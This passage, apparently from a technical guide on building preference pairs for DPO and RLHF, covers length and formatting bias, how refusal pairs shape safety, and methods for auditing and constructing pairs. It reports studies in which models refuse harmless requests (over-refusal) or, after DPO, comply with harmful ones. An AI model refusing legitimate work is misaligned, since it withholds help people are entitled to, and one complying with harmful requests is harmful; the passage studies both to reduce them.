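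The earlier example of ten pairs, scaled up to 70, shows why balancing can work. The longer answer wins 49 pairs and is more accurate in 35 of those. The shorter answer wins 21 and is more accurate in 14 of those. Balancing keeps only 21 of the 49 pairs the longer answer wins, and if it discards the rest at random, the winner will be more accurate in about 15 of those kept. Fitting the log-linear model to the remaining pairs gives an accuracy weight of $0.80/\beta$, as before, and a length weight of $-0.04/\beta$ instead of $0.80/\beta$. Balancing therefore removes almost all of the length bias, but it discards 40% of the pairs.

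The correlation hardly changed on RLCD. A reward model can give long answers high scores without rewarding length itself, for example if it rewards detail and detailed answers are longer. Another explanation, from Singhal and colleagues, is that their reward models learned little from most pairs, and the longer answer won in most of the few pairs they learned confidently. A balanced dataset can still contain such easy examples.

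The effect on the language model varied just as much. With the balanced Stack reward model, answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before reinforcement learning, and the judge preferred them to the ordinary reinforcement learning model's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, answers shrank from 94 to 82 tokens, and the judge preferred them only 44% of the time.

Balanced pairs don't teach a better length either. They tend to keep the model's answers at the length they had before training, most reliably when both answers in a pair have the same content.

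### Penalizing length in the loss

Park and colleagues left the pairs unchanged and altered the DPO loss. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens in an answer and $m$ for the margin, length-penalized DPO minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big).$$

This is Bhalla and colleagues' reward shaping formula with length as the trait and the sign reversed, so it suppresses the trait instead of amplifying it. If the chosen answer is longer, the added term accounts for part of the preference and the model has less left to learn. With $\alpha=0.01$, the pair's starting weight is 0.38 instead of 0.50 if the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer, and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter.

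In the log-linear model, the penalty subtracts exactly $\alpha/\beta$ from the length weight that ordinary DPO would have reached and leaves every other weight unchanged. In the ten-pair example, a penalty of 0.80 per unit of length would cancel the change in length and keep the whole gain in accuracy, without discarding any pairs. A larger penalty would make answers shorter than the reference model's. But the penalty has no effect when both answers in a pair have the same length, so a developer who matches lengths exactly can't also use it to shorten answers.

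Park and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters and used GPT-4 as the judge. The penalty made answers much shorter than ordinary DPO did, and the changes in win rate were not statistically significant. The team also compared penalized models with ordinary DPO models whose answers had the same average length. The penalized models' win rates were higher by nearly 20% on HH-RLHF and nearly 15% on the summaries. However, the ordinary models in that comparison had a larger $\beta$, which kept their answers short by keeping the whole model close to the reference. The result shows that a length penalty controls length better than a larger $\beta$ does.

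The penalty is the same for every token on every prompt, so it can correct a general tendency to write too much, but it can't teach a model that a summary should be short and a tutorial long.

### Rewriting answers to separate length from content

Natural pairs rarely show whether a labeler preferred an answer for its length or its content. To separate the two, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, started with 50,000 pairs sampled from a large preference dataset, all with a preferred answer that was clearly longer. For each answer, they used GPT-4o-mini to write versions with the same content at a different length, and versions with different content at the same length.

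The first kind served as a test. Suppose a reward model prefers the three-sentence Answer A to the one-sentence Answer B, and a rewrite shortens Answer A to one sentence. If the reward model now prefers Answer B, its original preference depended on length. Kim and colleagues flagged a pair if more than half of such comparisons reversed the preference, which happened for 47% of the pairs.

They then trained reward models on about 412,000 new pairs. Roughly half paired one original answer with a version of the other rewritten to the same length, and were labeled with the reversed preference. The rest paired an original answer with a version of the same length but worse content, and the original was labeled as better. The reward model under test produced the reversed labels, and no person checked them. If that model wrongly preferred Answer B to the shortened Answer A, the new pair would teach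 it to prefer the wrong date.

To measure the remaining bias, the researchers used pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. A reward model with a strong length bias picked the preferred answer in 24.9% of them. Full retraining on the new pairs raised this to 49.3%, which is about chance. The model no longer favored long answers, but it hadn't learned to recognize a better short one. Its average accuracy on a general test of reward models was also near chance, at 48.6% before retraining and 50.6% after.

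The two answers in each new training pair had roughly the same length, so the log-linear model predicts that training on these pairs would not undo an existing bias. Two other results fit that prediction. A reward model trained on the new pairs without first learning a bias scored 50.8% on the short-answer test. Retraining the biased model through only a small set of added weights left its score unchanged at 24.8%. The log-linear model does not explain why full retraining succeeded. Full retraining may have overwritten much of what the biased model had learned, or the model may have learned to give lower scores to the kind of content that usually comes in long answers.

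Kim and colleagues also used the reward models for reinforcement learning. Training with the retrained one made answers 45% shorter and raised the win rate against a fixed opponent from 28.5% to 32.6%. When win rates were statistically corrected for length, the increase was from 19.0% to 37.2%. Most of that larger apparent gain comes from the correction, which gives the model credit for winning with shorter answers.

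Rewriting can damage content, so a comparison meant to test length could end up testing quality instead. *DynaCF* (2026) describes safeguards for a related method. The method shortens the chosen answer only if it is much longer than the rejected one, and accepts the result only if at least 55% of the tokens overlap, or 75% for code. Mathematical answers and code must also keep all their numbers. If no rewrite passes, the original pair keeps its full weight in training.

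### Teaching length with explicit instructions

The right length often depends on something the prompt leaves out, such as whether the user is reading on a phone. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, therefore put a length limit in the prompt. They started with 3,200 pairs, dropped 223 whose answers differed by fewer than 10 words, and made two pairs from each of the rest by adding an instruction to answer in at most a certain number of words.

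In one of the new pairs, both answers are within the length limit and the label stays the same. In the other, the limit falls between the two lengths, so only the shorter answer complies. It becomes the chosen answer even if the labeler preferred the longer one. This gave 5,954 new pairs. The longer answer had won in 1,894 of the original pairs, so 1,894 labels should have been reversed, but *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports 1,083.

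In these pairs, the longer answer wins 64% of the time when both are within the length limit, but the shorter one always wins when only one is. A model that always preferred shorter answers, or always preferred longer ones, would get many pairs wrong, so the pairs don't teach a fixed preference about length. A model that checks the limit can fit both patterns. The pairs that Oh and colleagues made from mixed Korean and English prompts work the same way, because the right answer depends on the prompt.

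The researchers trained models with DPO on the original and new pairs together, which reduced violations of the limit and raised win rates. Their version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered a request for help with handwriting in 12, 31 and 70 words under limits of 20, 40 and 80, and in 456 words with no limit. The original pairs still favored longer answers when the prompt gave no limit, so the method trained the model to obey a limit but not to be brief without one.

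Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues tested leading models of 2024 and found that GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the length limit in 49% of its answers and Claude 3 Opus in 37%. The limits were demanding because each was the length of the shortest of three strong models' answers to the same prompt.

If the limit falls between the lengths of Answer A and Answer B, reversing the labels teaches the model to prefer a short answer with the wrong year to a longer one with the right year. A short, correct answer would work better as the chosen answer because it would show the model how to meet the limit without also teaching it that a less accurate answer can be preferable.

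Such instructions may also help against the general bias. In 2026, *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* proposed training a reward model on similar data so that it can distinguish length requirements from content preferences.

### Bold text, emoji, tables and dashes

Formatting is harder to isolate than length because it consists of several habits that tend to occur together. Bhalla and colleagues studied five of them in Llama-3.1-8B: bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes. DPO on Dolci made the model use them more. Parts of that dataset limit length differences, but this evidently didn't remove the differences in formatting.

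In each test, the researchers tried to stop the model from learning one habit, then counted all five habits by searching its answers for the relevant characters. They measured the result as recovery, where 0% is the rate after ordinary DPO and 100% is the rate after SFT. For example, if bold text appeared in 20% of answers after SFT and 60% after DPO, reducing it to 30% would be a 75% recovery.

The paper compared five kinds of intervention. Example filtering removes whole pairs, while token filtering removes only the tokens that a detector links to the habit. Reward shaping changes the loss, as the length penalty does. Activation steering pushes the model's internal activations toward the habit during training, so the weights don't have to learn it. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the habit to the training prompts, so the model associates the habit with the request. The request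 is left out after training.

Token filtering and reward shaping worked best overall, usually with little loss of general ability, though the results depended heavily on the detector. Token filtering suits formatting, which consists of a few identifiable characters. In another experiment, it was less reliable for traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence, which are spread across many words.

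Every method also changed habits it wasn't meant to. Unintended reductions improve a method's overall ranking, because the ranking averages the reduction in each habit over runs that targeted the others. This suits a developer who wants plainer answers in general, but not one who wants to remove emoji and keep tables. Sparse autoencoder features were the most selective detectors but reduced the habits less. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that these features are very narrow, with perhaps one for bold text in web formatting and another for bold text in scientific documents, so a developer who picks only some of them misses the rest.

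The detector causes some of these side effects. Some of the simpler detectors seemed to respond to elaborate style in general, so a penalty based on "bold text" also applied to answers with tables.

The data can also cause a penalty on one habit to reduce another. Suppose that whenever one answer in a pair has more bold text, it also has more tables, by the same amount. In the log-linear model, the two weights then always get the same update, and the loss depends only on their sum. A penalty of $\lambda$ on bold text lowers that sum by $\lambda/\beta$, and training takes half of the reduction from each weight. The penalty would therefore make tables rarer even if the detector of bold text were perfect. If some pairs break this pattern, training could eventually take the whole reduction from the bold-text weight, but when such pairs are rare, it will usually stop long before that.

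Better data can remove this ambiguity more easily for some habits than for others. A program can delete the emoji from an answer and leave the rest intact, which is how Moya and colleagues made ties for one of their experiments. But turning a table into prose also changes the answer's length and wording.

### When to match, balance or label

Matching pairs for length makes sense when the model already writes at a suitable length and the pairs are meant to teach something else. It also helps when the judge has a known bias toward long answers, because that bias can't affect a choice between answers of equal length. Capping the length difference only partly matches the pairs, so the developer should also check how often the longer answer wins among the pairs that remain. A program can match bold text and emoji exactly by stripping them from both answers, without discarding any pairs.

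Balancing is worth the extra work when something else in training is likely to change the length of responses, such as other preference data that the developer can't filter. Balanced pairs, unlike matched pairs, would resist that change. A length penalty is an easier alternative when the developer can't collect or rewrite answers, provided that the same penalty per token is acceptable for every kind of request.

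If the model's answers are the wrong length, or if the right length depends on the request, the developer has to consider length when labeling pairs. Some pairs should favor the shorter answer and others the longer one, for reasons evident from the prompt. The same applies to formatting. A model can learn to use a table to compare five phones and a sentence to give the year of an event only if the pairs include both kinds of request and the paired answers differ in format.

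## What do refusal pairs teach about safety?

Whether a model should refuse depends on the request, just as an answer's ideal length does. A model should not explain how to break into a neighbor's car, but it should help someone who has locked their keys in their own. Such requests look alike, which is one reason models refuse harmless ones, a mistake called over-refusal. Pairs that involve a refusal can teach three lessons, but a large set of "safety" pairs may teach only one.

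### Three kinds of refusal pair

A refusal-over-compliance pair teaches a model whether to refuse. The request is harmful, the chosen answer refuses and the rejected answer helps. A tone pair teaches only how to refuse, because both answers refuse a harmful request and the chosen one is more tactful. It might, for example, avoid calling the user a thief. A help-over-refusal pair teaches a model where to stop refusing. The request is harmless, the chosen answer helps and the rejected answer refuses.

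The log-linear model, with separate weights on "refuses", "refuses a harmful request" and "tactful", shows what goes wrong when a dataset has only one kind of pair. A refusal-over-compliance pair raises both refusal weights equally. A help-over-refusal pair lowers only the weight on "refuses", and a tone pair changes only the weight on "tactful".

Suppose the starting model refuses 60% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and half of its answers of every kind are tactful. The table shows what happens if training with $\beta=1$ brings the margin on every pair to 2.

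| Pairs in the dataset | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Tactful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 5% | 50% |
| Refusal over compliance | 92% | 13% | 50% |
| Help over refusal | 17% | 0.7% | 50% |
| Tactful refusal over blunt refusal | 60% | 5% | 88% |
| Refusal over compliance, and help over refusal | 92% | 0.7% | 50% |

Training only on refusal-over-compliance pairs more than doubles over-refusal. If the dataset has only help-over-refusal pairs, the model stops refusing most harmful requests, because it has no examples in which refusing them is the preferred answer. The model learns to treat harmful and harmless requests differently only if the dataset contains both kinds of pair.

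Tone pairs don't change refusal rates in this example because tact is equally common in every kind of answer. If only refusals could be tactful, favoring tact would make refusals more common, and the model would refuse 86% of harmful requests and 18% of harmless ones. A neural network can instead refuse less often as a side effect, as happened in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, where most pairs contained two refusals.

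### Recipes that leave the kind open

Methods for building safety pairs often don't determine which kind of pair they produce. After SFT, the Egyptian Arabic model Nile-Chat often refused legitimate questions. To correct this, Shang and colleagues took half of the safety-related examples from the SFT data and paired each original answer, as chosen, with the model's own answer, as rejected.

If the request is harmless and the model refused it, the pair favors helping over refusing. If the request is harmful, the original answer is probably a refusal, so the pair compares two refusals if the model also refused and favors refusing if it didn't. To work only on over-caution, a developer would keep just the pairs in which the original answer helps and the model's answer refuses. Shang and colleagues don't describe such a filter.

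For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues built safety pairs like their other pairs, from the best and worst of four sampled answers, but had the judge model score safety from 1 to 5. They kept a pair if the best answer scored above 3 and at least one point higher than the worst. This drops prompts on which all four answers were equally safe. However, a one-point gap could separate a refusal from a harmful answer, or a considerate refusal from a curt one, and the scores don't distinguish these cases.

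These pairs also made up less than 1% of the preference data (1,193 of 154,561 for the smaller model). The same judge scored answers in the rest of the data for helpfulness instead, and it would probably have given any refusal a low score. A dataset like this could therefore contain more pairs that discourage refusing than pairs that encourage it, even though its developers added pairs specifically for safety.

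### Chosen answers from a stronger model

An easy way to get safety pairs is to take the chosen answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from the model in training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first trained every model with SFT on the same 100,000 examples, half of them about safety. Then they ran DPO on pairs for 10,000 safety prompts, varying only where the answers came from.

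They tested each trained model on 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the percentage of answers that got a 5. The last column of the table gives a cruder measure, the percentage of answers that contain no stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot". Both averages cover all six models.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Average | No refusal phrase |
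|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 56 | 52 | 66 | 54 | 77 |
| A larger model's | The model's own | 50 | 62 | 68 | 55 | 85 |
| People's choice in the original dataset | The model's own | 64 | 56 | 68 | 57 | 86 |
| People's choice in the original dataset | The one people rejected | 27 | 25 | 41 | 26 | 74 |
| Best from six models | Worst from six models | 26 | 17 | 40 | 28 | 63 |
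| Best from eleven models | Worst from eleven models | 30 | 5 | 39 | 22 | 36 |
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | 16 | 3 | 29 | 14 | 54 |

In the last three rows, a reward model picked the best and worst answers. The models trained on their own answers gave the fewest fully harmful responses, and those trained to prefer another writer's answers to their own gave about four times as many. Tests of general knowledge and reasoning would not have revealed the problem, because each model's average score on five such benchmarks varied by at most two points across the sources of pairs.

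Comparing the third and fourth rows is most informative because the chosen answers come from the same source in both. Replacing the rejected answers from other models with the model's own more than doubled the attack success rate. Poor chosen answers therefore can't explain the failure. Using other models' writing can't explain it by itself either, since both answers in the fourth row came from other models.

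Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to surface cues that distinguish the two writers, which let a model fit the labels without learning anything about safety. To test this, they trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted cues, to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. On pairs that combined a GPT-4o answer with one of the model's own, its scores clustered near 1 for chosen answers and near 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap. On pairs of the model's own answers, the scores overlapped much more. The DPO loss likewise fell almost to zero within the first few steps on the GPT-4o pairs but declined slowly on the self-generated ones.

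Wang and colleagues then compared the classifier's loss with the attack success rate across the six models and every source of pairs. Attacks succeeded least often when the chosen and rejected answers were moderately hard to tell apart. They suggest that very similar answers may carry too little information about safety, or have inconsistent labels. This is a correlation among a few dozen trained models, so it doesn't give developers a target for how hard the answers should be to tell apart.

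They also looked for the cue, using pairs of people's preferred answers and the model's own. The attack success rate was 51% before any correction, 49% after matching average lengths, 60% after removing stray formatting and 53% after keeping only pairs of equal relevance to the prompt. With 100 test requests, these differences could all be due to chance. None of the three corrections solved the problem, so either the important cue was something else or several cues were interchangeable.

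The separability test doesn't rule out another possible explanation. The models had already been through safety training, so some of their own answers were presumably good refusals. Nobody checked whether GPT-4o's answer was safer than the one it replaced. If both answers refused, training on the pair made the model more likely to refuse in GPT-4o's style and less likely to refuse in its own. Ranking the model's own samples with a reward model is more likely to produce pairs in which one answer is safer. Counting the pairs of each kind in each dataset would help separate the two explanations.

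The advantage of self-generated pairs also depends on how safety is measured. On the refusal-phrase measure, pairs from the pool of eleven models did at least as well as self-generated pairs for all six models, and much better on average. After training on its own answers, Mistral-7B v0.3 used no refusal phrase in 68% of its answers, but GPT-4o gave the top harmfulness rating to only 3%. Many of Mistral's answers must have been neither a standard refusal nor full compliance. They could have been careful partial answers or unhelpful ones. Pairing another writer's answers with the model's own gave the worst results on both measures.

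### What the pairs in Dolci rewarded

A dataset can also make a model less safe by favoring compliance directly. Bhalla and colleagues compared models before and after DPO on requests that were harmful, harmless, or harmless but dangerous-sounding. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and two Olmo models (7B and 32B) on Dolci, and a 70B Llama model on the older Tülu 3 preference data. After DPO, the models refused fewer requests of all three kinds. In one example, the SFT model refused an unsafe request and redirected the user, while the DPO model mostly complied and added disclaimers.

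Help-over-refusal pairs alone produce this pattern in the table of hypothetical datasets. The drop in over-refusals is welcome, but the models became more willing to help in general instead of getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, so the cause is not specific to Dolci.

Bhalla and colleagues had to look at refusals in context to find out what the pairs rewarded. Refusals could win half the time across the whole dataset by winning on harmful requests and losing on harmless ones, which would be fine, or by doing the opposite, which would be bad. The researchers therefore grouped pairs by the content of both answers together, ignoring which one was chosen, so two pairs about graphic violence could land in the same group even if a refusal won in one and lost in the other. This gave 512 groups, typically with about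 480 pairs each.

Within each group, they measured whether features for refusal or any other trait were more common in the chosen or the rejected answers than in the rest of the data. They kept only results that had the same direction in both halves of the dataset. In some pairs, they found that the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request. These are refusal-over-compliance pairs with the labels reversed, so they teach a model to help when it should refuse.

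Removing such pairs can stop a model from learning the wrong lesson, but it can't make the model refuse more than it did after SFT. Reward shaping can, because it changes the weight of each remaining pair. If compliance wins in six of ten pairs about harmful requests and refusal wins in four, the first update of ordinary DPO favors compliance. With shaping as strong as in the playfulness example, where the term was 2 or −2, the four pairs that refusal wins have a total weight of 3.5 and the other six have 0.7, so the first update favors refusal. In the log-linear model, the final weight on refusing a harmful request rises from $-0.41/\beta$ with ordinary DPO to $1.59/\beta$ with shaping.

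The same term would weaken a preference that the developer wants the model to learn. If the helpful answer is preferred in nine of ten pairs about harmless requests, ordinary DPO lowers the weight on refusing them by $2.20/\beta$, while DPO with shaping lowers it by only $0.20/\beta$. Developers therefore have to consider which pairs to reshape, as well as how strongly.

Reward shaping was the only method Bhalla and colleagues tested that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests across the models while keeping refusals of harmless ones low. It also preserved much of DPO's improvement in general ability. The researchers could trade some of that ability for more refusals by varying the strength of the shaping term.

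Activation steering was harder to get right. When the researchers pushed the model's activations toward refusal while it trained on the chosen answers, the trained model responded less to the same push afterward. They suggest that training compensated for the push because the labels still favored compliance. Steering toward refusal on the rejected answers worked better. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and they left it out of the comparison.

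### Near-perfect training accuracy and no refusals

Pairs that correctly prefer refusal over compliance can also fail. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report three attempts to use DPO to make a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. The model was willing to help with almost anything. In the best-documented attempt, on the first version of the model, they paired good refusals with harmful answers that the model itself had written, so every pair differed in exactly the property they wanted to teach.

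A short run of 24 updates had almost no effect on the margin. A longer run of 153 updates, with twice the learning rate, raised the average margin to 1.03, and the model's implied score favored the refusal in nearly 100% of the training pairs. But when the model answered 16 new harmful requests, it refused none of them, and its answers to four of the training prompts didn't change.

These results are compatible because DPO's training accuracy measures change from the reference model. It counts a pair as correct if the refusal has gained more log-probability than the harmful answer, even if the refusal is still far less likely. The refusals' average implied score rose by 0.85. With $\beta=0.1$, their average log-probability therefore rose by 8.5, so a typical refusal became about 5,000 times as likely.

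That gain applies to the whole text. If a refusal has 20 tokens and the gain is spread evenly over them, each token becomes only 1.5 times as likely. A first token with a probability of 1% would rise to 1.5%, and the model would still nearly always begin by complying. If most of the gain fell on later tokens, the opening would change even less. Menezes and colleagues give the same explanation. During training, the model computes the probability of each refusal token given the earlier ones, but when it answers freely, it has to generate the first token itself.

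A test with 16 requests can't show that the true refusal rate was zero, since the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 19%. A much longer or more aggressive run might have worked. But the other two attempts also failed. One trained the first version of the model on pairs from an existing Portuguese dataset, and the other trained the second on third-party data, including about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful answers.

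Menezes and colleagues succeeded with imitation. They trained the second version with SFT on 1,539 refusals, mixed with examples of helping with benign requests and general instruction data. Before this training, the model refused only 1% to 3% of harmful requests. By an automatic count, the final version refused 97.2% of 218 new ones. The researchers read the six answers counted as failures and found that four were refusals in unexpected words and only one was clearly harmful.

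Imitation led to refusals of harmless requests, as the log-linear model predicts for training on refusals alone. In an early version, general data made up 11% of the training mix, and the model refused half of 34 harmless requests. Raising that share to 49% cut the refusal rate to 24%. The rate fell to 12% after the developers also added more examples of helping, including helping people in crisis. In a test of 184 harmless requests, the final model refused 9.2%.

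The researchers then varied only the share of general data, from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal fell from 32% to 6% as the share rose from 10% to 50%, then rose to 12% at a share of 60%. The model refused all 16 harmful requests at shares up to 30%, and 14 or 15 at larger shares. Each setting had only one training run and a small test, so the rise in over-refusal at 60% may be noise. The large drop before it is more convincing, and suggests that examples of helping matter as much when a model learns by imitation as help-over-refusal pairs do when it learns by comparison.

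DPO readily changed how often models refused in Wang et al.'s and Bhalla et al.'s experiments, probably because SFT had already taught those models to refuse. The Manacá model hardly ever refused to begin with, so a difference within the pairs was not enough to change its behavior, as with the goblin mentions.

### Making the manner of refusing an explicit target

Once a model refuses at the right times, its developers may want to control how it refuses. They can do this with pairs of refusals that differ in tone, but only for the aspects of tone that differ within a pair. If every sampled refusal lectures the user, no pair will teach the model to stop lecturing.

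In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI dealt with this by writing down the manner they wanted for three types of response. For a request to help with a crime, the model should give a short refusal with a brief apology and no moralizing. For a message about self-harm, it should decline to give dangerous information but respond with sympathy. For a harmless request, it should help.

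They broke these rules into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains an apology", "judges the user" or "provides the harmful information". A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, which gives numbers $\phi_i$. The total reward is

$$R(x,y)=R_{\text{help}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness and the $w_i$ are weights. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on this total.

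The weights come from comparisons. Mu and colleagues had a model write answers with known faults, such as lecturing in a refusal or refusing a harmless request, and fitted the weights so that better answers scored higher. This avoids the problem of shared properties because the developers decide in advance which properties will differ. The comparisons cover all three lessons: whether to refuse, how to refuse and when to help.

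The method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and over-refusal, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. A developer can also change the policy by rewriting a rule and refitting a few weights, without collecting new labels from people. The rules still require the model to sort each request into a type, which is difficult when the same information has both harmless and harmful uses.

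OpenAI later began judging answers to such requests by their content instead of deciding whether the model should refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes this approach. A safe completion gives as much help as the safety policy allows. It might explain a topic in general terms without operational details, or decline and suggest a safer alternative. The reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score.

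Suppose a user asks a question about chemicals that could come from a student or from someone planning an attack. A full answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal 0.2 and 1, and a general explanation with safety advice 0.7 and 1. The reward multiplies the two scores, giving 0, 0.2 and 0.7, so extra helpfulness can't make up for an unsafe answer. The explanation also gets a higher reward than the refusal, so training encourages the model to do more than refuse.

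According to Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, models trained this way were more helpful than models trained to refuse or comply, and safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. Their mistakes were also less harmful. A test that only checks for refusal phrases would miss much of this improvement, because it counts a careful partial answer as a failure.

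## How to build pairs for a behavior that would otherwise go untrained

To teach a behavior by comparison, a developer needs pairs whose answers differ in that behavior. The existing data may contain enough of these pairs, or the pairs may be rare or favor the wrong answer. Counting them takes little work and shows which pairs are worth building.

### Auditing the pairs

To audit the pairs, the developer first lists the behaviors the model should learn. For each behavior, the developer counts the pairs in which only one answer has it, then counts how often that answer was chosen. The table shows invented numbers for 10,000 pairs meant for a Korean assistant.

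| Wanted behavior | Pairs that differ | Wanted form chosen | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the facts right | 4,000 | 3,200 | +0.24 |
| Answering simple questions briefly | 3,000 | 900 | −0.12 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 150 | 60 | −0.003 |
| Answering in the user's language | 40 | 22 | +0.0004 |
| Admitting ignorance | 0 | – | 0 |

The last column is wins minus losses, divided by 10,000. It is the behavior's entry in $\mu$, which sets the direction of the first update. These pairs would make the model more accurate but also more long-winded on simple questions.

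The refusal pairs need attention even though their average is tiny. In the log-linear model, if nothing else in the data overlaps with refusing, the final weight depends only on the 60 to 90 split and falls by $0.41/\beta$, however rare these pairs are. The language pairs favor the right answer 55% of the time, but with only 40 pairs, the underlying rate could be from about 40% to 70%. No pair teaches the model to admit ignorance, so that behavior needs new pairs or a different training signal.

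A high count of contrasting pairs can still mislead if the behavior coincides with something else. If the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 3,600 of the 4,000 pairs, the developer should look for pairs in which a short correct answer is preferred to a long wrong one. How often the model already shows each behavior also matters. Preference pairs failed to teach goblin mentions and the Manacá model's refusals, which those models almost never produced beforehand. Behaviors this rare need SFT examples first.

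A program can count differences in language or length, but differences in most other behaviors need a judge. Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini list the three most prominent differences between the answers in each of 200 sampled pairs and pick the better answer for each difference. They then checked each difference against a list of relevant properties, such as truthfulness, and irrelevant ones, such as sarcasm. In pairs that Llama-2-7B-Chat had written itself, only 42% of the differences were relevant and favored the chosen answer.

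A sample of 200 pairs is too small for rare behaviors. If 40 of 10,000 pairs differ in language, the sample has a 45% chance of containing none of them, so the developer has to search the whole dataset for such pairs.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) audited five public preference datasets in full. A language model labeled each prompt's topic, difficulty and quality, and a reward model scored both answers. In four of the datasets, the reward model agreed with the dataset's preference label in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some disagreements may be the reward model's mistakes, and others may involve nearly identical answers. Djuhera and colleagues used their labels to select pairs from all five datasets. The mixture was 30% smaller than the best of the five and did better on key benchmarks. A reward score doesn't show in what respect one answer is better, so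 an audit of particular behaviors needs further labels.

Developers who sample new pairs after each round of training should also repeat the audit. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) trained a model on school mathematics, and the share of its answers in the required format rose from 42% to 98%. The paper studies models that check such answers, but the same change affects preference pairs. Two answers sampled at random would differ in format 49% of the time before this training and 4% afterward. New pairs would therefore do little to maintain the format while the model learned something else.

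### Revising an answer

Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), a method from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, creates pairs by editing. The model in training writes an answer, which becomes the rejected answer. A stronger model improves it while changing as little as possible, and the revision becomes the chosen answer.

For the one-sentence Answer B about King Sejong, the reviser would correct the year and change nothing else. The resulting pair, unlike the original, would differ in accuracy but not in length. The reviser could also target language by translating an English answer into Korean.

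Even a light revision can introduce a second difference between the answers in a pair. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to revise answers to 32,000 prompts for clarity, correctness and engagement. In one case, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to judge how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" was to a table of five restaurants, and wrote that two of them were in Paris. The revision corrected the number to three and kept the outline, but it also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

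Across the dataset of revised pairs, 43% of the tokens that appeared in either answer appeared in both, compared with 39% for two samples from Llama and 24% for a Llama answer and a separate GPT-4 Turbo answer. The two answers in a revised pair were only a little more similar than two ordinary samples. An instruction that names a single property would probably produce closer pairs.

The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo's separate answers is the main experiment because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers in both datasets. Both runs used APO-zero, a loss that raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The revised pairs raised the benchmark score by 2.9 points on average over 18 checkpoints, while the separate answers lowered it by 2.7. The implied scores of chosen and rejected answers followed very similar paths in the two runs, so a developer who watched only the margin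 between them would not have known which dataset was lowering the benchmark score.

Ordinary DPO gave less consistent results on the revised pairs, with an average change of −1.7 points on one version of the benchmark and +2.8 on another. It also lengthened the model's answers by 966 characters, compared with 341 when the pairs were the model's own answers ranked by a judge. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest telling the reviser not to make answers longer.

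The method requires one call to a stronger model for each pair, so a developer whose own model is already the strongest available cannot use it unless people do the revising.

### Asking for the good form and the bad form

In contrastive prompting, the developer writes two versions of a prompt, asking for the wanted form in one and its opposite in the other. The same model answers both, and the answer to the first version becomes the chosen one. This requires neither a stronger model nor a judge. Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation (RLCD), the source of the synthetic conversations in Singhal and colleagues' study of length, is based on this idea.

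The training prompt then contains neither request. If a request stayed in, the model would mainly learn to obey it, but users will seldom think to make that request. Dicta-LM's developers likewise removed an instruction when they taught their model which language to use after a tool call.

The reliability of the labels depends on how often the model follows the prompt. Suppose the model answers in Korean 95% of the time when asked for Korean, and in English 90% of the time when asked for English. About 85.5% of the pairs will have the intended contrast, 14% will have two answers in the same language, and 0.5% will have reversed labels. A program that identifies languages can remove the last two groups. For a property like tact, the developer would need a judge or would have to accept some useless pairs.

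A request for one property can change others. For example, an answer written to be unhelpful is often short, which may be one reason the longer answer won more often in the RLCD pairs. Specifying the same length in both requests would reduce this problem. Each pair requires two sampled answers and no human labels.

### Reversing the instructions an answer broke

When a prompt contains several instructions, the better answer may still break a few of them. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by changing the prompt rather than the answers.

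Suppose a prompt has six instructions, A to F. One answer follows A, B, C and D, and the other follows D, E and F. The first follows more of them, so an ordinary method would choose it. The feature difference would be

$$\Delta\phi=(1,\,1,\,1,\,0,\,-1,\,-1),$$

and training on the pair would discourage the model from following E and F. Reverse Preference Optimization replaces E and F with their opposites. If E requires fewer than 200 words, for instance, the new prompt requires at least 200. The chosen answer now follows all six instructions and the rejected one follows only D, so the difference becomes $(1,1,1,0,1,1)$.

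The developer can also make a second pair from the same two answers by marking the other answer as preferred and reversing A, B and C. Together, the two pairs teach the model to check the prompt, as the pairs with explicit length limits did in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*.

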